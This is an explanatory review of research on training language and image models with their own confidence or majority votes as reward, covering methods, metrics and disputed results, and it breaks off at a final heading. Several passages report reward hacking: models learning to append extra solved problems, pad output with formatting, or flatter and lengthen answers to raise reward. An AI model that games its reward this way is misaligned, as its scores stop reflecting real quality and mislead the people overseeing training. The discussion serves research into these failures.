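# Can a generative model's confidence in its own output serve as a training signal?

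## What self-assessed confidence is and how it becomes a reward

A generative model is a program trained on many existing examples to produce new text, images or other material. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Many image models start from random noise and remove it gradually. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses one such design, rectified flow, in which developers blend pictures with noise in varying proportions and train a network to predict the difference between the noise and the picture. To make a new picture, the program follows those predictions in small steps from pure noise towards an image that fits a written description. Both procedures involve chance, so the same request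 can yield a good output on one run and a poor one on the next.

Learning from examples teaches a model to imitate. To make it good at a task, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Normally the reward is external, meaning it comes from a source outside the model, such as an answer key, a program that tests code, or a second model that predicts human preferences. For images, object detectors and text-recognition software can check whether the picture contains what the description asked for.

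External rewards cost money, and in some fields they become scarce. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a model matches or exceeds human experts in a specialised domain, reliable labels are hard to get at any price.

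An intrinsic reward would avoid both problems, because it comes only from the model in training. The obvious candidate is self-assessed confidence, meaning any score that a model gives its own output without outside information. Training on this score sounds circular, but it could improve the model's accuracy if the model is more confident when it is correct. For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly on six tries out of ten, and is more confident on those six. Training it to prefer its more confident answers could then make it answer correctly on all ten.

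### Where the score comes from

Researchers get a confidence score from the model's internals, from agreement among its samples, or by asking the model. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three on the same 1,000 questions per language, using the probability the model gives its answer, how often that answer comes up in repeated samples, and a percentage the model writes out.

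Measuring confidence from a model's internals takes the least extra computation, since the model computes the numbers anyway. For text, the internals provide token confidence, such as self-certainty, the average distance between the model's next-token distribution and a uniform one. For images, they provide denoising confidence, which is how accurately the model recovers noise added to its own finished picture.

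Agreement is harder to measure because it requires many samples for one task prompt (the text that asks for an output, such as a question or an image description) and a rule for deciding when two outputs match. It suits mathematics because final answers are easy to compare, but many general tasks, as He and colleagues point out, have no suitable criterion for a vote.

Asking a model for its confidence requires an assessment prompt, which tells the model to judge or rate an output. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, repeat the question, show a proposed answer, and offer the options True and False. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to True, so it combines asking the model with reading its internals. With stated confidence, the model just writes a number, such as "73%". Some researchers combine the task prompt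 and the assessment prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use one instruction that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is right. It still helps to distinguish the two prompts, because a vague task prompt leaves open what a good output would be, while a vague assessment prompt leaves open what the number should measure.

The idea of learning from confidence predates language models. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* applied it to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed classes. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and is zero when the classifier is certain. Grandvalet and Bengio trained on labelled examples as usual and added a penalty on the entropy of predictions for unlabelled ones. This should help when the classes form well-separated clusters,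 since a boundary that avoids ambiguous cases is then probably the right one. On artificial data, the average error was 14.9% with the labelled examples alone, 14.1% with the penalty added, and 10.4% for a classifier that had every label. They also tried data in which the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. Tuning against labelled examples then set the penalty's weight close to zero, and the penalty did no harm. A purely intrinsic reward lacks this safeguard because it uses no labels to determine how far to rely on confidence.

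Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models can assess their own answers using P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. On tasks ranging from trivia to writing code, answers from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 50% than its answers were overall. Without worked examples in the assessment prompt, however, P(True) was mostly near 50% regardless of the answer. Samples from larger models were also harder for models of every size to judge than samples from smaller ones. The experiments did not use self-assessment as a reward.

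### Ranking and calibration

"Confidence tracks quality" can mean that better outputs get higher scores, or that the scores are accurate as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls scores discriminative in the first case and calibrated in the second.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one right output and one wrong output at random from the whole dataset, and write s⁺ and s⁻ for their scores. Then

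AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

A perfect ranking gives 1 and a useless one 0.5. Within-prompt concordance applies the same idea to pairs that share a task prompt. With q for the quality of an output and s for its score,

concordance = P(s_a > s_b | q_a > q_b, same prompt) + ½ P(s_a = s_b | q_a > q_b, same prompt).

Quality here may be a grade as well as a plain right or wrong, which makes the measure usable for images.

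Calibration needs scores that make sense as probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N outputs into bins by confidence, ten bins as a rule, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared miss,

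Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

with p_i the confidence in output i and y_i equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25. The Brier score mixes calibration with ranking, so a bad value does not reveal which of them failed.

A model can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a model is right half the time and gives every right answer a confidence of 0.25 and every wrong one 0.15. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.45 and its Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every answer. If it did assign 50% to every answer, its ECE would drop to 0 and its AUROC to 0.5.

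Real models show the same split. Kim and Kang fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets and measured the token confidence of those answers after different preceding text. The average ECE was .309 after a bare question and .308 after the prompt that had produced the answers, while the AUROC rose from .568 to .757. The ECE barely changed because average confidence went from mostly too low, at .149, to always too high, at .732, and the errors were nearly equal in size.

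Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three evaluations. An adjustment that keeps scores in the same order cannot improve their ranking.

### From a score to an update

Several of the methods that turn scores into training use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model first produces a group of outputs to one task prompt, and a reward source scores each. The program subtracts the group's mean score from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is called the advantage:

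A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here is a group of four, with made-up confidence scores as the reward. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22.

| Output | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 | right |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 | right |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 | wrong |

The update raises the probability of every token in outputs 1 and 2 and lowers it for outputs 3 and 4. Clipping limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update. A penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and gave this penalty a weight of 0.04.

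The scores correctly order three of the four pairs in the table that match a right output with a wrong one, a concordance of 0.75. That is good for this field, but the update still reinforces one wrong answer and suppresses one right one. Such mistakes can cancel over many groups if they are random. But if wrong outputs score higher than right ones for a consistent reason, such as their style, training strengthens that style.

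Calibration also doesn't matter, because adding 0.05 to all four scores, or dividing them all by ten, doesn't change the advantages. Tiny differences can therefore count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.603, 0.601, 0.599 and 0.597 yield exactly the advantages in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related side effect, in which groups with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong have a small spread and so produce larger advantages. If every score is identical, the spread is zero, and *OR Else* (2026) explains that programs add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

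### Why a good score over a whole dataset can be useless

Suppose a model answers an easy prompt ten times, gets nine right, and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.9. It then answers a hard prompt ten times, gets two right, and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.3. Pooling the twenty answers gives 11 right and 9 wrong, or 99 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. In 72 pairs, the right answer is to the easy prompt and the wrong answer is to the hard one, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 2 pairs, the right answer is to the hard prompt and has the lower confidence. The other 25 pairs share a prompt, so they are ties and count as half. The AUROC is (72 + 12.5) / 99, or about 0.85. Calibration also looks excellent, with an ECE of 0.05.

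The score is useless as a reward for GRPO, which subtracts each prompt's mean reward. Every answer to the easy prompt scores 0.9, so the mean is also 0.9 and every advantage is zero. The same happens with the hard prompt. The score distinguishes the easy prompt from the hard one, but subtracting the mean removes that difference. An answer key applied to the same outputs would have given the one wrong answer to the easy prompt an advantage of −3 and each of the two right answers to the hard prompt +2.

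Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the point in a formula. If λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems).

In the example, λ is 25/99. It is far smaller in a large dataset, because nearly all pairs contain answers to two different problems, and it is zero when there is only one attempt per problem. Any score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within problems, however well it does overall. One such score is a second measure from Kadavath and colleagues, who trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. This measure reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions, but it cannot identify the better of two answers to the same question.

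Measurements suggest that much of the confidence in real models is of this kind. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored answers from five models to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One token confidence measure, the gap between the most probable token and the twentieth, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question, which made up under 1% of all pairs. Self-certainty averaged 0.615 within questions, ranging from 0.529 to 0.672 across models. Some of the difference between cross-question and within-question results comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which raise the cross-question AUROC but can't be used in within-question comparisons. Excluding those questions reduced the difference considerably.

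Bulut reconstructed a published method for predicting, from a model's internal state four tokens into its reasoning, whether the final answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, within problems. For AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.9454 for a predictor that uses only the task's difficulty and no information about the run. So a high correlation between confidence and quality over a whole dataset does not establish that confidence is a usable reward. The relevant measure is how well confidence tracks quality among outputs for the same prompt.

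### What happens when the score becomes the target

Even a good within-prompt concordance describes only the outputs the model produced before training on the score. Training on it can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, outputs with a high reward tend to be good, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs for which a high reward no longer indicates quality. Models trained on human preferences learn to write at length and to flatter. Rewards based on answer keys can be hacked too, since a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a proof.

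An intrinsic reward complicates training because each update changes the scorer as well as the outputs. GRPO cancels any rise in confidence that a whole group of outputs shares, so a model gains no reward by becoming more confident about everything. It can still gain reward by writing in a form that gets high confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation get higher token confidence than ordinary words in all five of their models. They did not train on the score, but in training, an answer padded with formatting would presumably get a higher reward than a plainer one, whether or not it was correct. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this kind of drift but does not correct its direction. If the drift goes far enough, the result is collapse, in which the intrinsic reward keeps rising while real quality falls sharply.

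A classifier can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes how a large enough network can satisfy an entropy penalty, which penalizes uncertain predictions, by bending its decision boundary around a handful of data points.

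## Language models rewarded for certainty about their own words

Token confidence takes the least compute of any intrinsic reward, and in 2025 several groups trained language models on it alone. The best-known method is Intuitor, introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the answer key in a standard GRPO set-up for mathematics with a reward for self-certainty. Models trained this way improved about as much as models trained with the key. The reason is less clear, because rewards that carry no information about correctness have also improved some models.

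### What each reward measures

At every position i in an output o, the model assigns a probability p_i(j) to each token j in its vocabulary V. With U for the uniform distribution, the formula for self-certainty is:

self-certainty = (1/|o|) Σ_i KL(U ‖ p_i) = −(1/(|o| |V|)) Σ_i Σ_j log(|V| × p_i(j)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the model gives every option equal probability, and it has no upper limit.

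Other groups chose different quantities. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low entropy, using the average over all positions of

H(p) = −Σ_j p(j) log p(j)

with its sign reversed. They call the method RENT. EM-RL, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, also rewards low token entropy but uses REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO. In RLSC, the method of Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, the relevant quantity is the probability of the whole output. Training maximises Σ_y p(y|x)², the chance that two outputs y to the same task prompt x are identical. RLSF, from van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, uses the gap between the two most probable tokens,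 averaged over the tokens of the final answer only.

A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show how these differ. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is the average of log(0.25/p) over the four tokens, where p is each token's probability. The first token contributes −1.03 and the other three contribute 0.92 each, so the average is 0.43.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy | Top-two gap |
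|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0 |

All three measures show more confidence in the second row than in the first. They give conflicting results for the third, where the model's probability is split evenly between two tokens. The gap is zero, but self-certainty is three times as high as in the first row. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly depends on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. Entropy weights tokens by their probability, so very unlikely tokens barely affect it. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and a model that gives "12" and "13" equal probability can still have high self-certainty if it gives almost none to the rest.

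Unlike all three, the probability of the whole output depends on which token the model actually picked. In the first row, picking the most likely token multiplies the output's probability by 0.7, and picking any other token multiplies it by 0.1. Every extra token lowers the product, so this reward favours short outputs. Taking the logarithm and dividing by length removes that bias, but then a model can raise its score by adding predictable text. When Zhao and colleagues trained on both versions, outputs shrank with the raw probability and grew too long with the length-adjusted version.

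RLSC weights each sampled output in training by its probability, and Li and colleagues found that adding a small constant to this weight, for example 0.1, improved results. But that constant is far larger than the probability of any long output. Three hundred tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of about two in ten million, so with the constant added, all long outputs get practically the same weight however confident the model was. The gains from that version may therefore have little to do with confidence.

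### Intuitor against an answer key

Zhao and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained on the 7,500 problems in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each update used 128 problems, with seven attempted solutions per problem, and a weak penalty (weight 0.005) for moving away from the starting model. The comparison runs used the same settings but rewarded answers that matched the answer key.

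The table gives percent accuracy on two sets of math problems, MATH-500 (competition level) and GSM8K (grade-school level), and on two programming tests, LiveCodeBench (writing programs) and CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output). The larger models had somewhat different training settings.

| Model | Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | before training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
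| | answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| | self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | before training | 63.6 | 55.3 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| | answer key | 75.0 | 82.9 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| | self-certainty | 75.0 | 87.3 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | before training | 67.4 | 75.1 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| | answer key | 75.8 | 91.7 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| | self-certainty | 77.0 | 92.3 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

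In mathematics, rewarding self-certainty came within about three points of rewarding agreement with the answer key for the 3B model (3 billion parameters), and matched or beat it for the two larger models. Zhao and colleagues put more emphasis on programming, which the training did not cover. The 3B model's LiveCodeBench score rose by 65% in relative terms with self-certainty and not at all with the answer key. They suggest that self-certainty favours explanations the model itself can follow, because it rewards every token of the reasoning and the answer key rewards only the final answer. Their trained models did start to reason in words before writing code. But at 7B and 14B the two rewards are within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench, and self-certainty leads only on CRUXEval-O, by about four points. With OLMo-2, an open model from another family, the LiveCodeBench score rose from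 2.3% to 2.8% under either reward, and the CRUXEval-O score fell. So the transfer to programming looks real for some Qwen models, but it is not a general advantage of self-certainty.

Before training, the 7B model scored lower than the 3B model on grade-school math problems and on both programming tests. It could probably solve many of the problems but failed to give its answers in a usable form, since a larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic. If so, training could raise its scores a lot without improving its reasoning.

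The recipe was also not robust. The original settings made the larger models collapse at the very start of training. The 7B model, for example, solved its problem and then moved on to an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues simplified the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every question), lowered the learning rate and sampled sixteen solutions per problem instead of seven. They expect the wording of the system prompt to matter a great deal, since it is the only other guidance the model receives. A base version of Llama 3.2, one not trained to follow instructions, started with near-zero accuracy and did not improve.

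### Whether certainty tracks correctness

Zhao and colleagues found that right answers on MATH-500 had significantly higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and that the difference was clearest in the model trained with Intuitor. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same statistical test on the same question set and concluded that self-certainty could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training on self-certainty had raised the model's confidence in both.

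These findings can be reconciled, because a test with 500 questions can detect a difference that is far too small to sort answers by. Both comparisons also pooled answers to different questions. Zhou and colleagues found that self-certainty is only a weak signal among answers to the same question, though a weak signal could still move a model in the right direction over many groups of samples.

Ghimire and colleagues also tracked three rewards (self-certainty, token entropy and length-adjusted sequence probability) through 300 updates of Qwen2.5-3B. For all three, the moving correlation between average reward and true accuracy was close to zero. I think this result is about whether the average reward can be used to monitor training. GRPO learns from differences within a group, not from changes in the average between updates, so the correlation could be zero even if the rewards ranked answers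 well within each group. But someone training without labels would have no other number to watch, and couldn't tell from this one when accuracy starts to fall.

Prabhudesai and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with confidence and accuracy rising together in two of their runs. That is weak evidence too, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. More usefully, they found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, correlated best with accuracy, while confidence in the early tokens showed little correlation. This favours scoring only the answer, as RLSF does, over averaging across the whole response, as Intuitor does.

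### A scorer that changes with the model

Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current version of the model. To test whether this matters, Zhao and colleagues ran a second version in which the starting model, kept fixed, did all the scoring. Around the hundredth update, the model in that run learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. The fixed scorer gave this extra text high self-certainty scores, so the reward went up while responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run with the updating scorer stayed stable. They attribute the difference to the model being able to learn to exploit a fixed scorer, whereas an updating scorer changes as the model does.

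The experiment shows that a fixed scorer is easier to exploit, but not that an updating one is safe. There is reason to doubt that it is, because a model generally becomes more certain about the kind of text it is trained to write. Ghimire and colleagues kept the published settings, including the updating scorer, but went through the problems about six times instead of once. Accuracy eventually fell, and the model had learned to append unrelated questions to its answers, which is almost the same trick. At least for Qwen2.5-3B, updating the scorer seems to delay reward hacking but not prevent it.

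### How much depends on the starting model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models with rewards based on self-certainty, token entropy and length-adjusted sequence probability. Most base models improved for about 20 updates and then declined. With self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 updates, then fell to 45.4% by update 80. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 63.6% and declined without improving first.

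Their explanation is that confidence rewards help models that start out too uncertain. To test it, they averaged the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions to get models with different initial entropy. Those with an entropy of 0.489 or more improved considerably, and those at 0.436 or below improved little or not at all. This fits the explanation, but the models also differed in how well they followed instructions, so entropy may not be the cause.

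An analysis of the answers to MATH-500 supports the simpler reading. Zhang and colleagues sorted the responses of Qwen2.5-3B by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format:

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The published total for 40 updates is 235, but the individual counts add up to 261. In the first 20 updates, the number of answers that would earn credit rose by 28 while the number of correct answers fell by two, so the whole early gain came from better formatting. Confidence training easily fixes some of the mistakes the model had been making, such as second-guessing a correct solution until the response reached its length limit. The model used words like "wait" and "however" less often as training went on, which at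 first helped it finish its answers but later seems to have stopped it from checking its work.

One model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, kept improving for longer, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its extensive training in mathematics. With self-certainty as the reward, its score rose from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH-500 and from 26.5% to 77.9% on GSM8K. Much of the GSM8K gain probably also came from better formatting, since a model that can solve half of a set of competition problems should not fail three-quarters of a set of grade-school ones.

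Van Niekerk and colleagues also found that the benefit of RLSF depended on how well calibrated the model was before training. RLSF raised the score of Phi-2, a poorly calibrated model, from 54.5% to 61.1% on a test of common sense. For Gemma 2, which was better calibrated, they describe the benefit as mainly speed, since the trained model does about as well in one attempt as the untrained model does by choosing the most confident of ten.

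Prabhudesai and colleagues provide the best evidence that confidence training does more than correct the format of answers. They compared their confidence reward, RENT, with a reward for correct format alone on six instruction-tuned models. RENT did better in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.4% with the format reward and to 82.3% with RENT. These gains also contradict the claim that instruction-tuned models cannot benefit from confidence training. However, on four of the five tests, the models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training questions, and on that test the format reward did better than RENT for three of the six models.

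### Gains from random rewards

If a model improves after training on its own confidence, it is tempting to conclude that the confidence tracked quality. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed why this does not follow. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly useless rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% at the start, and it gained

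- 29.1 points with an answer key,
- 27.1 points with a majority-vote reward,
- 24.1 points when the reward went to answers matching a wrong label,
- 21.4 points when a coin toss decided the reward,
- 13.8 points when any answer in the right format earned it.

Rewards such as the coin toss generally had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, a competition whose questions were published after the models' training data was collected, rewarding answers that matched the answer key worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

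Coin-toss rewards cannot teach a model mathematics, so the training must have brought out something it could already do. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it could not run the code. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. Code appeared in 65% of answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. The increase in code cannot be the full explanation, though. If every answer had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from coin-toss rewards.

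According to the February 2026 revision of the paper, random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because GRPO's clipping limits how much a token's probability can change, in proportion to its current probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so habits that are already common have more room to grow. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO drifted towards whichever action had been more probable at the start. They also found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

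Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias it introduces is too small to act as a learning signal, though it does lower entropy. They also found that lower entropy does not by itself improve accuracy, which is evidence against crediting RENT's gains to entropy alone. They argue that random rewards help a strong model because it produces few wrong answers that those rewards could reinforce, and they report gains in Llama and QwQ models too.

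Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch such models from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

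Memorisation does not fully explain the gains from random rewards either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two successive versions of one OLMo-2 model on identical outputs and random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the quality of the outputs cannot explain the difference. In another test they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. The 68.5% figure comes from the best of 32 runs, and identifying that run requires an answer key, so random rewards are not a practical training method. But the experiment suggests that a clear, structured task prompt produces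 part of what looks like learning from a reward.

One control for confidence rewards is to run the same training with random rewards. When Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, the model got much worse, so Intuitor's gains on that model were more than a side effect of GRPO. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy over five tests was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with random rewards, 55.5% with Intuitor and 57.7% with RENT. The gain from random rewards was about half as large as Intuitor's and a third as large as RENT's. RENT's lead over Intuitor comes largely from one test of 30 questions.

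### The dispute over baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards, and found that most had understated how good the models were before training. Poor choices of prompt, sampling settings or answer-reading software had lowered the untrained models' scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when evaluated properly.

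The gains reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depend heavily on its starting score. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4% on MATH-500 and Li and colleagues reported 51.4%, but other evaluations put it at about 64%. Li and colleagues note that the original model often fails to function properly when tested directly. Measured from 64%, rewards from a coin toss raised the score by about 7 points instead of 21, and rewards from an answer key by about 14 instead of 29. RLSC's gain falls from 21 points to about 9.

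This correction may be too harsh, because a better evaluation might also raise the scores of the trained models. The only way to find out is to test both versions under the same conditions. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and asked researchers to release their trained models so that others could do the full comparison.

The team behind the random-reward experiments has conceded a good deal. Its follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in capability. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for Intuitor's gains, since the method also worked on OLMo-2, whose training data are public. It raised that model's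 accuracy on MATH from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% when training used the answer key.

I think the evidence suggests that confidence rewards carry more information than random rewards and improve some models in ways that better formatting does not explain. But the headline gains also reflect better formatting and low baselines, so they cannot be used to estimate how well confidence tracks correctness.

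### Confidence before other rewards

If confidence training mainly teaches a model to finish its answers and present them properly, it should be most useful early on. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through the problems on self-certainty, then for a second pass on the answer key. The model reached 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the key. After a single pass, averaging the two signals at every update gave 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from the key alone.

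The order of training also matters. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning improved models first trained to lower their entropy, based on 16 repetitions on four mathematics tests. Entropy training after ordinary reinforcement learning steadily reduced accuracy.

Ghimire and colleagues added self-certainty to the verdicts of a second model that checks each step of a solution. Training on the verdicts alone worked at first, but the model being trained then stopped putting its final answers in the required box, so an automatic checker marked them wrong. Rewarding self-certainty had quickly taught the model to use the box, and training with both rewards remained stable.

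## Language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer

Under a majority-vote reward, a model produces several outputs for the same prompt and is rewarded for those that reach the most frequent final answer. This builds on the common practice of asking a trained model the same question many times and keeping the most frequent answer, which usually improves accuracy. The winning answer often has far less than half of the votes, so "majority" is used loosely.

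Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a training method. For each question, their program

1. samples 64 outputs from the model,
2. extracts the final answer from each and finds the most frequent one,
3. keeps 32 of the outputs and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the vote and 0 if it does not,
4. updates the model with GRPO.

When the same question comes up again, the updated model generates new answers, which determine a new majority answer. The method is called TTRL, for test-time reinforcement learning, because the models train on the test questions, without the answers. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training on three sets of competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

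| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, the 7B model did almost as well as one trained on the same questions with the correct answers. But some of these gains have the same explanation as the gains from confidence rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 46.7%, far below the 64% it scored in other evaluations. The 1.5B version provides stronger evidence. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, and its responses to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on the easiest problems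 alone, it solved 71.2% of them, using 624 tokens on average. A model that does about equally badly on easy and hard problems is probably failing to finish or present its answers, and the majority vote rewards outputs that do finish.

### Why a wrong vote still gives mostly correct rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was correct for 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were scattered, so they often differed from the majority answer even when it was also wrong, and they correctly received a reward of 0.

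The reward can still be a poor training signal on those questions. Suppose that out of 20 outputs, three share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 16 each give a different wrong answer. The shared wrong answer wins the vote. Sixteen of the 20 rewards are correct, but training reinforces only wrong outputs and suppresses the right one as much as the 16 scattered wrong ones. The within-prompt concordance is 0.42, worse than chance.

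In general, let m be the share of outputs with the voted answer and t the share with the right one. If the vote is right, every right output scores above every wrong one and the concordance is a perfect 1. If the vote is wrong,

concordance = ½ × (1 − t − m) / (1 − t),

which is always below 0.5. So a majority-vote reward ranks outputs perfectly on some questions and worse than chance on all the others. What makes it useful is how often the vote is right, and 37% is about three times the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

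### Early reports of collapse

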